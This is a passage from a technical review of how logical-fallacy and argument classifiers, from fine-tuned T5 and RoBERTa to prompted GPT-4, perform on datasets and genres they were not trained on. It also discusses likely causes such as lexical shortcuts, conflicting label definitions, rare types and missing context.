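Pan and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They trained T5 to name the type of fallacy, using single datasets and two combinations. One combined Argotario, LOGIC and the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues, and the other combined Argotario, LOGIC, the presidential debates and the propaganda news. They used T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, and the smaller T5-large, and averaged three runs of each. To keep only genuine fallacies, they removed slogans from the debates and five techniques, including loaded language, from the news.

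The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Test texts | Model | Trained on this dataset only | Trained on several, including this one | Trained only on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | T5-3B | 83.2 | 81.9 | 57.0 |
| Reddit | T5-large | 77.8 | 80.4 | 38.9 |
| Debates | T5-3B | 62.4 | 56.4 | 33.2 |
| Debates | T5-large | 41.5 | 56.2 | 37.2 |
| Propaganda news | T5-3B | 38.4 | 43.3 | 12.6 |
| Propaganda news | T5-large | 38.6 | 39.8 | 8.8 |

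T5-large scored 56.2 on debates when trained on them along with three other datasets, and 19 points lower when trained only on the other three. T5-3B lost 23 points in the same comparison, so the two sizes behave much alike. Without debates in its training data, T5-large scored only four points below the model trained on debates alone, but that model was weak, so the small gap is weak evidence that T5-large copes well with unfamiliar debates.

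For comparison, random guessing gives a macro F1 of at most about 100 divided by the number of types, which is 20 for the five types in the debates and 8 for the 13 in the news. T5-large without news training scored barely higher than that on the news.

The debates come closest to a pure change of genre. All five of their types occur in the other training data, though not in the speech of presidential candidates and not always under the same definition. Argotario and LOGIC both contain appeals to emotion and ad hominems, LOGIC contains false causes, the Reddit data contains slippery slopes, and all three contain appeals to authority. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test set has only 154 texts and macro F1 gives rare types as much weight as common ones.

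The labels also change for Reddit, where three types (appeals to nature, tradition and worse problems) have no counterpart in the four datasets the model was trained on. If T5-3B had missed all three, it would have needed an average F1 of 91 on the other five types to reach 57.0, and even the model trained on Reddit averaged only 83. T5-3B almost certainly recognised some of the three from the list in its instructions, where names such as "appeal to nature" are self-explanatory. The propaganda labels include several, such as doubt and flag-waving, that none of the other three datasets uses, so unfamiliar labels probably account for part of the drop on propaganda too.

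The Reddit reference scores may be slightly too high. Pan and colleagues merged the corpus's validation and test texts into one test set. If they also used the validation texts to choose settings or decide when to stop training, the models trained on Reddit had an advantage.

### Two test sets without a reference score

Pan and colleagues also tested the two combined models on the COVID-19 corpus of Musi and colleagues and on MAFALDA, neither of which they used for training. On COVID-19 claims, every version of T5 scored between 12 and 15, while guessing among the nine types would give about 11. It is unclear whether the unfamiliar text caused these low scores, because no score exists for the same test after training on COVID-19 claims.

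Alhindi and colleagues provide a rough substitute. Their T5-large scored 9 on COVID-19 claims after training on that corpus alone, and their T5-3B scored 28 after training on five datasets that included it. They split the data differently from Pan and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, 28 is low for a model trained on the corpus, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the claims themselves, whose faults often can't be seen without a fact-checker's comments.

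Most of MAFALDA's texts come from the Reddit corpus, so it hardly tests transfer to a new genre. T5 may also have seen some of them in training. T5-3B scored 31.5 on MAFALDA when it had trained on Reddit and 35.6 when it hadn't, so familiarity with the main source of the texts didn't help. T5-large scored about 25. All three scores are far above the 4 that guessing among 23 types would give.

The labels did change, because Helwe and colleagues relabelled every text. A classifier that reproduced the old labels perfectly would still lose points on MAFALDA. Pan and colleagues also kept only the most frequent fallacy type in each text, so some correct answers count as errors. The MAFALDA scores show how well a classifier adapts to a new list of types, but they are weak evidence of how well it handles new genres.

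### From quiz questions to real arguments

Jin and colleagues built LogicClimate to test whether a model trained on quiz items could handle real discussion of climate change. They collected all the climate news articles that the website Climate Feedback had reviewed by October 2021. Two native English speakers read each article sentence by sentence, marked the fallacious passages and classified them using LOGIC's 13 labels. Each example consists of the sentence or sentences around a marked passage and can have several labels. The dataset has 1,079 examples, averaging 36 tokens each.

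They then tested two models trained on LOGIC: the ordinary Electra encoder and their own version of it, which compares an argument's structure with the logical form of each fallacy.

| Micro F1 | Tested on LOGIC | Tested on LogicClimate | LogicClimate, after further training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | 53.3 | 22.7 | 23.7 |
| Structure-based Electra | 58.8 | 27.2 | 29.4 |

Both models lost more than 30 points. The structure-based model still led, by 4.5 points instead of 5.5, which Jin and colleagues present as a success of their method. But both scores are low. Intentional fallacy makes up 25.6% of the labels in LogicClimate, compared with 6% in LOGIC, so a program that gave every passage that label would have a micro F1 of at least 25.6. Ordinary Electra scored below that, and the structure-based model barely above it.

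Further training on climate news added only one or two points (last column). It should have helped much more if the drop came mainly from climate news being unfamiliar. About a thousand examples may be too few to learn 13 types from, or the labels may be too inconsistent to learn. Similarly, T5-3B reached a macro F1 of only 20 on Alhindi and colleagues' own corpus from the same website, even after training on it. The fall from 53 to 23 therefore probably overstates how much the change of genre lowers scores.

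*Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* reports that most models scored lower on LOGIC after propaganda news was added to its training data. It concludes that the two kinds of data are "prohibitively different", even though they share fallacy types.

A 2026 test in *Beyond Logical Forms* gives a milder result, though it involves no trained classifier. The paper used the language model o4-mini to extract fallacy patterns from LOGIC, then added them to the same model's instructions for classifying fallacies in other datasets. For comparison, it also extracted patterns from the Reddit corpus and the debates.

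| Accuracy of o4-mini | Reddit | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| Patterns from LOGIC | 84.7 | 65.5 |
| Patterns from the same dataset | 83.8 | 74.1 |

The Reddit test set has only 105 texts, so a difference of one or two points there is a matter of one or two texts. The patterns from quiz items carried over to Reddit without loss, but the model can hardly have needed them, since it did nearly as well without any patterns. On the debates, the patterns from LOGIC slightly lowered accuracy but raised macro F1 from 50.8 to 56.3. Patterns from the debates themselves did better on both measures (74.1 accuracy and 64.9 macro F1), so even a strong language model gained from examples of how fallacies look in the genre it was tested on.

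### The same eight types in different comments

Yeh and colleagues trained a BERT model and an entailment model separately on CoCoLoFa and the Reddit corpus, then tested each trained model on both datasets. This is the cleanest comparison because both datasets consist of comments and have the same eight fallacy types, though the CoCoLoFa comments were written on request.

| Model | Trained on | Naming the type: Reddit | Naming the type: CoCoLoFa | Detection: Reddit | Detection: CoCoLoFa |
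|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Reddit | 70 | 62 | 68 | 73 |
| BERT | CoCoLoFa | 51 | 86 | 63 | 86 |
| Entailment model | Reddit | 70 | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Entailment model | CoCoLoFa | 61 | 87 | 56 | 84 |

The models lost 9 to 24 points on the other dataset when naming the type of fallacy. Both datasets used the same set of labels, so the losses come from differences in the texts and in how each team assigned the labels.

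F1 falls less in detection, by 5 to 14 points, but some of the models could hardly tell fallacious comments from the rest. The two models trained on Reddit scored 73 and 75 on CoCoLoFa's test set, where 481 of the 798 comments are fallacious and a program that called every comment fallacious would score 75. They flagged around nine in ten of the fallacious comments, but only 62% of the comments they flagged were fallacious, compared with 60% of the whole test set.

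The Reddit corpus is about half fallacious, so calling everything fallacious would score about 67 on it. BERT trained on the corpus itself scored only 68. BERT trained on CoCoLoFa came within five points of that, which is weak evidence for the dataset because 68 is so close to the trivial score, though Yeh and colleagues count the result in its favour.

The CoCoLoFa paper also tested its models on 500 *New York Times* comments labelled by a linguist. CoCoLoFa imitates this kind of text, but BERT trained on it had an F1 of 28 on these comments when only the eight types counted as fallacies, compared with 86 on CoCoLoFa's own test set. Precision fell from 83% to 18%, partly because fallacies of the eight types are much rarer in real comments. Recall, which doesn't depend on how common fallacies are, fell from 89% to 64%, so the model also missed more of them. The BERT trained on real Reddit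 comments did no better, with an F1 of 23.

When the linguist's other types, such as ad hominem, also counted as fallacies, the F1 of the model trained on CoCoLoFa rose to 53. The score nearly doubled with the same model and comments, so a result on new text can depend heavily on which fallacy types the labels cover.

The 2026 results of Singh and colleagues allow a similar comparison for false alarms. On ordinary non-fallacious comments from the Reddit corpus, an encoder trained on Reddit raised about two thirds fewer false alarms than one trained on CoCoLoFa. On generated sound arguments that resemble fallacies, it raised more, wrongly flagging 62.0% of them against 42.9% for the encoder trained on CoCoLoFa. Training on Reddit therefore helped the encoder judge ordinary Reddit comments, but not sound arguments that look fallacious.

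Scores can also fall when the source changes but the genre and labels stay the same. Pittiglio's text model scored 28 points lower on the 2024 election debates than on validation data, about the same drop as T5-3B had on debates when its training data included none. The recent tests are therefore consistent with the earlier findings, but they make it harder to attribute the drops to genre alone.

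### Fourteen arguments written for the test

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023), in *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, went furthest in testing classifiers on text unlike their training data. They combined parts of the Reddit corpus and the presidential debates into a training corpus of 1,038 fallacies and 1,650 non-fallacious texts. The fallacies are of four types: ad hominem, appeal to authority, appeal to majority, and slippery slope. They removed duplicate debate snippets so that the same snippet could not appear in both training and test data, and kept a tenth of the corpus for testing.

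A RoBERTa encoder reached a macro F1 of 79.6 at deciding whether a test text was fallacious, and 66.5 at choosing between the four types and "none". The first score probably overstates how well the encoder detects fallacies. All 402 debate texts were fallacious and all the non-fallacious texts came from Reddit, so an encoder could label every debate text correctly by recognising how politicians talk.

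For the test outside this domain, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote 14 short arguments, each set out as premises and a conclusion. The arguments cover seven of Walton's schemes, with one sound and one fallacious example of each. In the sound appeal to an expert, a professor of virology says that sneezing can spread viruses. In the fallacious one, Stephen Hawking, presented as an expert on AI, says that AI could end the human race.

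The encoder trained only to detect fallacies judged eight of the 14 arguments correctly. It caught six of the seven fallacies but also flagged five of the seven sound arguments, for a macro F1 of about 53. The encoder that chose between the four types and "none" got ten right. It labeled both expert arguments appeals to authority, and it labeled two arguments from common practice "none". One of these defended wearing black at a funeral and the other driving ten miles an hour over the speed limit, each on the grounds that most people do it.

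Fourteen arguments are too few to measure how far scores fall, since guessing by coin toss would get ten or more right about 9% of the time. The pairs still help show what kind of mistake occurs, because the two arguments in each pair share a scheme and differ in whether the reasoning holds up. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence suggest that the encoder classified arguments by their resemblance to its training texts.

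The ranking of the systems also changed. On the corpus, GPT-4 without training examples had a macro F1 of 51.1 at detection, far behind RoBERTa's 79.6. On the 14 arguments, it got 12 right and mistook two sound attacks on a person's credibility for fallacies. One of these doubted a student's claim that someone else had copied his exam answers, because the student had cheated on several exams before.

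## Why do trained classifiers fail on new kinds of text, and what helps?

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence suspected that their encoder classified arguments by how closely they resembled its training texts. Other researchers blame differences between datasets in the names and meanings of labels, the shortage of examples of rare fallacies, or the fact that a classifier often sees only a sentence or two of a longer exchange.

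All of these could lower scores, but a cause explains the drop on a new source only if it does more damage there than on familiar text. A classifier trained on only four straw man arguments, for example, will be poor at finding them anywhere, including in its own dataset. Several remedies have raised scores on datasets used in training, but only a better score on datasets not used in training is evidence that a classifier generalises.

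### Words that happen to predict the label

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label. Suppose most comments about vaccines in a training set are appeals to nature. A classifier can lower its loss by linking the word "vaccine" to that label without learning anything about the argument, but that link doesn't help it classify comments on a forum about cars. Researchers call this a lexical shortcut.

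The largest test for such shortcuts comes from a neighbouring task, argument identification, in which a program decides whether a sentence is an argument. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17, from sources including medical abstracts, Wikipedia, company earnings calls, Change My View and the US presidential debates. They took 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each dataset, then fine-tuned four encoders on one dataset at a time and tested each on all 17.

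The best encoder for each dataset averaged a macro F1 of 79 out of 100 when trained and tested on that dataset. On other datasets, 97% of the results were below that average, 62% below 65, and 8% below 50, which is about what a coin toss would score. The researchers tuned the training settings on a sample from the target dataset, so results on a completely new source would probably be a little worse.

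To find out what the encoders relied on, Feger and colleagues removed function words, discourse markers such as "because", and punctuation, which make up about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The best encoder still averaged about 73 on familiar datasets. The researchers conclude that the encoders depend largely on content words, which indicate a sentence's topic but not its reasoning.

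The same removal lowered the scores of three of the encoders by two points or less on other datasets, but this is weaker evidence because their average was already below 60 and had little room to fall. The result on familiar datasets is harder to dismiss, although content words can also be legitimate evidence. A human reader might guess that "increase routes people transport easily" is a proposal followed by its benefit.

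One of the 17 datasets, AEC, has the opposite shortcut. In AEC, a sentence counts as an argument if it contains one of five markers, such as "so", "if" or "I agree that". Encoders trained on AEC scored up to 96 on it, but no more than 63 on any other dataset. Without the markers, the best score on AEC was 59. The words that become a shortcut therefore depend on how people built the dataset.

The danger is similar for fallacy classifiers, but the words they rely on are probably different. Singh and colleagues found that their encoder, trained on CoCoLoFa, relied on an argument's scheme and hardly at all on its topic. When Jin and colleagues masked the content words in LOGIC, ordinary Electra kept most of its score. Phrases typical of a fallacy type, such as "experts say", seem to matter more than topic words. Results on CoCoLoFa may understate the role of topic, though, because its workers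 were assigned a fallacy type regardless of their article's topic. In the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues, some fallacies are probably more common in some topics.

For labels such as loaded language and name-calling, annotators marked the emotive words themselves. A classifier that learns these words has therefore learned the task rather than a shortcut, at least to the extent that other writers use the same words.

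One of the two remedies Feger and colleagues tested is the encoder WRAP, which had extra training in telling sentences that express an inference from sentences that only inform. When each encoder was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the one left out, WRAP averaged 66, against 63 to 65 for the others. Much of its lead comes from TACO, a dataset of tweets on which it scored 76 and the others 55 to 65. TACO also defines arguments in terms of inference and information, so WRAP's extra training was close to the test task. Over the other 16 datasets, WRAP leads RoBERTa by less than one point.

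The other remedy is more varied training data. RoBERTa averaged 57 after training on a single dataset and 65 after training on 16 datasets other than the test dataset. That closes about a third of the gap to the 79 that encoders reach on familiar data. Some of the gain may come from having about 16 times as many training sentences.

For fallacies, the most direct remedy is to add pairs of sound and fallacious arguments to the training data, as Singh did. Because the two arguments in a pair share much of their wording, a phrase like "experts say" no longer predicts the label. The pairs raised F1 by only 0.4% on familiar text, the usual test, but they cut false alarms on Reddit arguments by more than half. The Reddit test was small and covered only detecting fallacies, not naming their types, but it used text that the classifier had not trained on.

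### Labels that are missing or mean something else

A classifier with one output per fallacy type cannot predict a type that was missing from its training data. Its score also drops if a new dataset defines a familiar label differently and the classifier still applies the old definition, even if it interprets the argument correctly.

In 2022, Alhindi and colleagues tried to address both problems by training one T5 model on five datasets. Each training example includes an instruction that lists the fallacy types allowed in its dataset, sometimes with definitions. They hoped the model would learn what examples of a fallacy type have in common across datasets, rather than the peculiarities of one dataset. The table gives macro F1.

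| Test texts | T5-large, trained on this dataset only | T5-large, trained on all five | T5-3B, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 14 | 59 | 64 |
| Propaganda news | 30 | 41 | 56 |
| LOGIC | 45 | 62 | 66 |
| COVID-19 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| CLIMATE | 4 | 17 | 20 |

Training on all five datasets improved the scores on every test set, but each test set came from one of those five datasets. The scores therefore don't show how well the model would do on a sixth. When Pan and colleagues left a dataset out of training, T5 scored much lower on that dataset, even though its training data included several others.

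Much of the 45-point gain on Argotario comes from a weak baseline. T5-large had done unusually badly on Argotario alone, where BERT reached 38 with the same training data. On COVID-19 and CLIMATE, accuracy rose by only five and four points. Macro F1 rose more because the model began to recognise some rarer fallacy types instead of mostly predicting the common ones.

The results for appeals to authority, one of only two types found in all five datasets, suggest what conflicting definitions might do:

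| Dataset | What the annotators counted | Training examples | Test examples | F1, T5-large | F1, T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | Irrelevant authorities | 92 | 29 | 75 | 77 |
| LOGIC | Appeals to ethics, authority or credibility | 196 | 33 | 60 | 70 |
| Propaganda news | Also genuine experts, if there is no other evidence | 57 | 17 | 52 | 49 |
| CLIMATE | Authorities without credibility or knowledge, and altered statements | 32 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
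| COVID-19 | The same as CLIMATE | 26 | 8 | 57 | 24 |

The researchers gave T5 a single definition of this type for all five datasets, so the instructions must have contradicted the labels in at least one. Scores are lower on the propaganda corpus, which has the most unusual definition, than on Argotario and LOGIC. But the propaganda corpus also has fewer training examples than either, and the two corpora with the fewest examples have the lowest T5-3B scores. The drop from 57 to 24 on COVID-19 is based on eight texts. The results in the table could mean that definitions matter, but a shortage of examples would explain them about as well.

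Differences in definition don't always hurt classification. The merged type "causal oversimplification" combines false causes with incomplete ones, yet T5-3B did better on it than T5-large in three of the four datasets that contain it. Alhindi and colleagues suggest that the model can recognise the causal claim these arguments share.

Putting definitions of the fallacy types in the instructions can also help. T5-3B reached a macro F1 of 62 on LOGIC after training with definitions and 55 after training with names only. For whataboutism in the news, which is easily confused with doubt, the score was 43 with definitions and 17 with names only. On CLIMATE, the definitions lowered macro F1 from 21 to 18. Definitions might be more useful for types missing from the training data, but this experiment couldn't test that because all the types were in the training data.

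Some apparent errors are also due to faulty labels. The expert who reviewed 70 of T5-3B's errors on the propaganda news agreed with the dataset's label in 75% of cases and with the model's in 15%, and chose a third label in the remaining 10%.

### A contest with the same tweets labelled three ways

Argument identification provides a better test of how much definitions matter. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) asked teams to build systems that work on unseen datasets. The organisers supplied 1,700 sentences from each of ten datasets that Feger and colleagues had used. They ranked the systems on 340 tweets from an enhanced and anonymised version of TACO, which was not in the supplied data.

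Each tweet has three labels. One follows TACO's original guidelines, one follows the guidelines of a dataset of persuasive essays, and one follows those of the presidential debate dataset. The essays and debates were among the ten training datasets. The labels therefore change while the text stays the same, which separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the kind of text. These are some of the macro F1 scores, out of 100:

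| System | Ten training datasets | Tweets, essay guidelines | Tweets, debate guidelines | Tweets, original guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 81.5 | 62.2 | 65.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 80.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| Different models for different datasets | 81.3 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, prompted | 75.3 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 73.1 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 84.1 |

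The fine-tuned Mistral had the best average on the ten training datasets but came last on the tweets, so a team choosing by scores on familiar data would have picked the worst system. GPT-5.2 won the contest despite having the second-lowest average of the eight entries on the training datasets.

RoBERTa scored 76.8 on test sentences from the essays and 67.5 on tweets labelled by the essay guidelines, a loss of nine points with the change of text. On the same tweets labelled by guidelines it had not trained on, it scored 60.3, another seven points lower. Mistral lost 17 points in the first step and 11 in the second. Calculated from the debates instead of the essays, RoBERTa lost nine and seven points, and Mistral lost 11 and 14. By this measure, unfamiliar text and unfamiliar definitions lower scores by about the same amount.

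Both prompted models did best on TACO's original labels, so those labels aren't simply harder to predict. The models may have scored well partly because they had already seen TACO, which has been public for some time, although the organisers built the new test set to reduce that risk. The share of tweets that count as arguments may also differ between the three sets of labels, which would affect macro F1. Still, no fallacy experiment separates the two causes as cleanly as this one.

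Feger and colleagues' results also suggest that definitions matter. When they left one dataset at a time out of training, the best encoder scored only four points lower on the presidential debates than when it was trained on them. It lost 39 points on AEC, with its five markers, and 24 on a dataset that counts only sentences conveying a particular aspect of an argument. If classifiers transfer this well to the debates in this task, the way politicians talk is unlikely to be the only reason fallacy classifiers do badly on them.

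The team called the-wildcards worked around the problem by choosing a model according to the dataset each sentence came from. On six of the ten training datasets, its system exactly matched the scores of the fine-tuned Mistral, which suggests that it used that model there. On the tweets, it scored 12 to 32 points higher than Mistral alone, depending on the guidelines. This approach keeps the benefit of fine-tuning on familiar text without relying on it elsewhere, provided that the system can identify which text is familiar.

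### Too few examples of rare types

If a type has only a few training examples, a classifier may learn nothing about it, or learn features specific to those examples. Language models can now write more examples cheaply. In *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators*, Alhindi, Muresan and Nakov (2023) had GPT-3.5 write up to 100 new examples per type for each of the five datasets in the 2022 experiment, leaving out types that were already common. They then trained T5-3B on the original and synthetic examples together. The best results came from showing GPT-3.5 one real example and asking it to write a similar one.

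| Macro F1 | Original data only | With synthetic examples | T5-3B in the 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 54 | 61 | 64 |
| Propaganda news | 36 | 52 | 56 |
| LOGIC | 45 | 76 | 66 |
| COVID-19 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| CLIMATE | 18 | 33 | 20 |

Synthetic examples improved the score on every dataset, with large gains on some rare types. The score rose from 0 to 63 for whataboutism in the news dataset, and from 8 to 68 for LOGIC's "fallacy of extension", its name for a straw man. Nothing raised the score for straw men in the news dataset above 0, but that dataset has four training and six test examples of them.

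The gains look smaller beside the last column. The 2022 model, trained without synthetic examples, beat the 2023 baseline on all five datasets and the augmented model on all except LOGIC and CLIMATE, where synthetic examples clearly helped. One possible reason for the 2022 model's strong results is that it saw every training example with at least two different instructions, which is itself a simple form of augmentation.

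Showing GPT-3.5 five examples and asking for five more worked less well. The new texts tended to copy one of the five, so they added little variety. GPT-3.5 also imitated game answers and quiz items more closely than climate news and COVID-19 claims, the kinds of text with the fewest real examples.

Adding generated examples to a dataset can also make its labels less consistent, as a prompt printed in the 2023 paper illustrates. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 a sentence from the propaganda news in which a television host cites Robert Epstein, a social scientist, on Google's power to sway elections. The accompanying context calls Epstein an expert on Google, so the sentence fits the corpus's rule that citing a real expert without other evidence is a fallacy. GPT-3.5 responded with an example in which a dog groomer vouches that the earth is flat. This is a textbook appeal to an irrelevant authority,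 which fits Argotario's definition better than the propaganda corpus's.

All the test texts came from the five training datasets. Alhindi and colleagues note that unseen domains, such as political debates, still need to be tested. *MisSynth* (2025) reports a similarly limited result on *Missci*. Its system retrieves passages from scientific sources and has a language model write fallacious arguments based on them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on these arguments raised its F1 by more than 35 points. However, the improvement was measured on *Missci*'s own test set, and the synthetic examples were written to suit that benchmark.

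Augmentation can also lower scores. *MALTO at FadeIT* describes an entry in the Italian contest by Salami, Rodia and colleagues, who used ChatGPT to paraphrase posts containing fallacy types with fewer than 100 examples. This added 2,445 posts, more than twice as many as the organisers had supplied. On the team's own test split, micro F1 fell from 57.5 to 47.1, and even macro F1, which gives rare types more weight, fell from 31.2 to 23.2.

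The researchers blame noisy labels, since each paraphrase kept the labels of the original post. This is plausible for labels that depend on exact wording. If a paraphrase replaces "insane climate tax" with "unreasonable climate tax", the label "loaded language" may no longer apply. Posts in this dataset usually have several labels, so paraphrasing a post with a rare label also adds examples of the common labels that occur with it. Salami and colleagues report that the data remained heavily imbalanced. Giving errors on rare types extra weight in the loss, without adding posts, helped those types more. It raised macro F1 from 31.2 to 37 but lowered micro F1 by six points.

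The two outcomes are compatible because new arguments add variety, which paraphrases mostly don't. Alhindi and colleagues generated new arguments of a given type, with one label for each text, while Salami and colleagues generated paraphrases of existing posts, each with all of the original post's labels.

### Information that lies outside the text

A classifier often can't recognise straw men, red herrings and some other fallacies from the marked passage alone. The obvious remedy is to give it more of the surrounding text.

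In 2023, Alhindi and colleagues added the sentences before and after each passage from the propaganda and climate news. The baseline's macro F1 barely changed on propaganda, from 36 to 37, and fell from 18 to 15 on CLIMATE. For the model with synthetic examples, macro F1 fell from 52 to 47 on propaganda and from 33 to 23 on CLIMATE. Doubt was one of the few fallacy types whose scores improved.

The researchers suggest that different fallacies need different context. To recognise a straw man, a system needs the original argument, and to recognise cherry picking, it needs the general trend in the evidence. Neighbouring sentences are unlikely to contain either. The experiment therefore shows that adding neighbouring sentences is a poor remedy, but other kinds of context may still help.

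The results also show that a classifier can recognise whataboutism without seeing the argument it answers, contrary to a common assumption. The baseline scored 0 on this type with or without the neighbouring sentences. With synthetic examples, the scores were 63 without those sentences and 62 with them, so the model had lacked examples of this type. The test set has only ten cases, but the improvement is too large to come from one or two answers.

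In 2022, the same group had found that T5-3B did better than T5-large on several such types, including red herring and whataboutism in the news, while the two did equally well on loaded language and name-calling. They suggested that a larger model has more background knowledge, which can make up for missing context. But these types are also rare, so the larger model may instead have done better because it needs fewer examples.

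Pittiglio compared several ways of adding earlier sentences from a presidential debate as context for the sentence being classified. The simplest was to join them to that sentence, which gave a validation macro F1 between 48 and 59 with one to six sentences of context, compared with 61 without context. A second design encodes the context separately as one vector and combines it with the sentence's own vector. It beat the model without context at five of the six lengths. A third design lets the model weigh parts of the context by their relevance to the sentence, and its best version scored between 62 and 66 at all six lengths.

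Pittiglio concludes that text context helps. The last of these designs supports this best because its gains, though small, are consistent, but they come from a validation set of only about 250 sentences. His contest entry used context and still scored three points below a baseline with an LSTM on the 2024 debates. The contest results include no version of his system without context, so we can't tell whether context helped there. Adding the audio of earlier sentences lowered the score at every context length.

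Touché's organisers rewrote Reddit comments to include their context, which avoids the problem of how to combine a text with its context. Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa encoder raised about as many false alarms on the rewritten comments as on the originals. But it had been trained on comments without added context, so training on rewritten text might still help.

### Which explanations have the best support

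For fallacies, the best-supported explanation is that classifiers react to phrases associated with a label. Singh and colleagues changed whether arguments were sound while keeping their schemes, and their encoder still flagged most of the sound versions as fallacious. Their paired arguments then reduced false alarms on text from outside the training data, as one would expect if the explanation is right. It is less clear whether reacting to such phrases also explains why classifiers give real fallacies the wrong type.

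The next explanation is that datasets define their labels differently. Touché's relabelled tweets are good evidence that conflicting definitions lower scores for arguments, but the evidence for fallacies is indirect, such as the many texts whose label changed when Helwe and colleagues relabelled them. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to score one classifier on the same texts labelled under two sets of fallacy guidelines. MAFALDA's 200 texts, which have both old and new labels, would be an easy place to start.

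It is hard to rank unfamiliar genre among the causes of failure because datasets that differ in genre usually differ in other ways too, and nobody has isolated its effect for fallacies. Even CoCoLoFa and the Reddit corpus differ in their labelling as well as their text.

It is well established that a shortage of examples of rare fallacies contributes to low macro F1 on familiar datasets. There is hardly any evidence that it also contributes to the drop on new datasets, because the experiments with synthetic examples used test texts from the same sources as the training data. Researchers could test this by leaving one dataset out of both the training data and the prompts for generating examples, then evaluating the classifier on that dataset.

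Missing context is the easiest cause to see in individual examples, but it has the weakest experimental support. If a text leaves out the argument that a straw man distorts, the straw man is equally hard to recognise in a familiar newspaper and an unfamiliar one. Missing context therefore probably limits scores on all text more than it explains the drop on new kinds of text. No experiment has yet given a classifier the specific context that a fallacy type requires, such as the opponent's actual words for a straw man, and measured the effect on a dataset left out of training.

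## Do large language models that need no training examples do better?

A zero-shot model has not been trained on a fallacy dataset, so it can't have learned that dataset's quirks, and it can choose from any list of fallacy types in the prompt. It should therefore do better than a fine-tuned classifier when the text or the labels change. Published tests mostly support this, but zero-shot models usually do worse than a classifier trained on the kind of text being tested.

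### GPT-4 against the T5 models

Pan and colleagues prompted seven language models on the datasets they had used for T5. Their simplest prompt contains the text, a list of fallacy types (with or without definitions) and an instruction to pick one. The table gives the macro F1 of GPT-4 in their 2024 tests, next to the best score of any T5 model.

| Test texts | GPT-4, no training examples | Best T5 without training on this dataset | Best T5 with training on it |
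|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 79.1 | 57.0 | 83.2 |
| Argotario | 78.9 | – | 72.4 |
| LOGIC | 50.4 | – | 65.0 |
| MAFALDA | 48.7 | 35.6 | – |
| Debates | 42.3 | 37.2 | 62.4 |
| Propaganda news | 34.8 | 12.6 | 43.3 |
| COVID-19 | 20.5 | 14.6 | – |

GPT-4 beat every T5 model that had not been trained on the dataset in question, by 22 points on both Reddit and the propaganda news. T5 models that had been trained on the dataset beat GPT-4 on every dataset except Argotario, and by 20 points on the debates. On this evidence, the choice between prompting and training depends on whether there is enough labelled text of the relevant kind.

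GPT-4's lead over T5 on unfamiliar debates is the least certain of these results. It is only five points, and with 154 texts in the test, even plain accuracy would have a margin of error of about eight points. Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, scored 43.3 on the same debates, slightly above GPT-4.

The advantage also comes more from GPT-4 than from prompting in general. On MAFALDA, the other six models scored between 22 and 33 with the simple prompt, all below the best T5.

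Pan and colleagues also tried five schemes in which the model works through several rounds before naming a fallacy type. In the scheme with the best average rank, the model first summarises the text or infers its context, then judges whether the reasoning is sound, and then picks a type. In another, the model writes its own definition of every type on the list and applies those definitions to the text.

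The extra rounds raised GPT-4's scores by 1.6 points on average and those of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by 7.5. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers compared the best of five multi-round schemes with the better of two simple prompts, and chose both by their scores on the test texts. In 12% of cases under the top-ranked scheme, the models named a type that was not on the list or found no fallacy where there was one, compared with 4% for the simple prompt with definitions.

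### Where GPT-4 went wrong

GPT-4 overused the label "hasty generalization". Pan and colleagues found it applying the label to post hoc arguments, appeals to popularity and false analogies. When GPT-4 wrote its own definitions, it described hasty generalization as "a conclusion based on insufficient or biased evidence", which is true of many fallacies. Someone who concludes that washing the car brings rain has insufficient evidence, and so does someone who believes a claim because it is popular.

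GPT-4 answered "no fallacy" for most of the COVID-19 claims. A careful human reader might have done the same without the fact-checkers' comments that the annotators had.

On the debates, GPT-4 tended to choose slippery slope and post hoc, while Llama 3 8B tended to choose appeal to emotion, ad hominem and false authority. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that classifying fallacies requires advanced reasoning. But most of the fallacies in the debates are appeals to emotion, so Llama scored only slightly lower than GPT-4 (39.4 against 42.3) despite its simpler choices.

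GPT-4 still scored below the trained T5 models when its prompt included labelled examples. With two randomly chosen examples of each fallacy type, its score rose to 55.1 on LOGIC and 44.6 on the debates but fell to 31.6 on the propaganda news.

### Adding questions to the prompt

Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, report much larger gains from a prompt that a language model builds for itself:

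1. GPT-3.5 writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of it, and a statement of its goal.
2. It turns each of these into a question about the text.
3. The classifying model names a fallacy three times, once with each question. The probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer serve as a confidence score.
4. The model answers a final time with all three questions and their order of confidence in the prompt.

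Jeong and colleagues give the example "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks", which they call a faulty generalization. The question based on the text's goal is what it reveals about the speaker's attitude towards girls. Under MAFALDA's guidelines the text would not be a fallacy, since it has the same form as the inference that Biden loves Trump because all Americans do.

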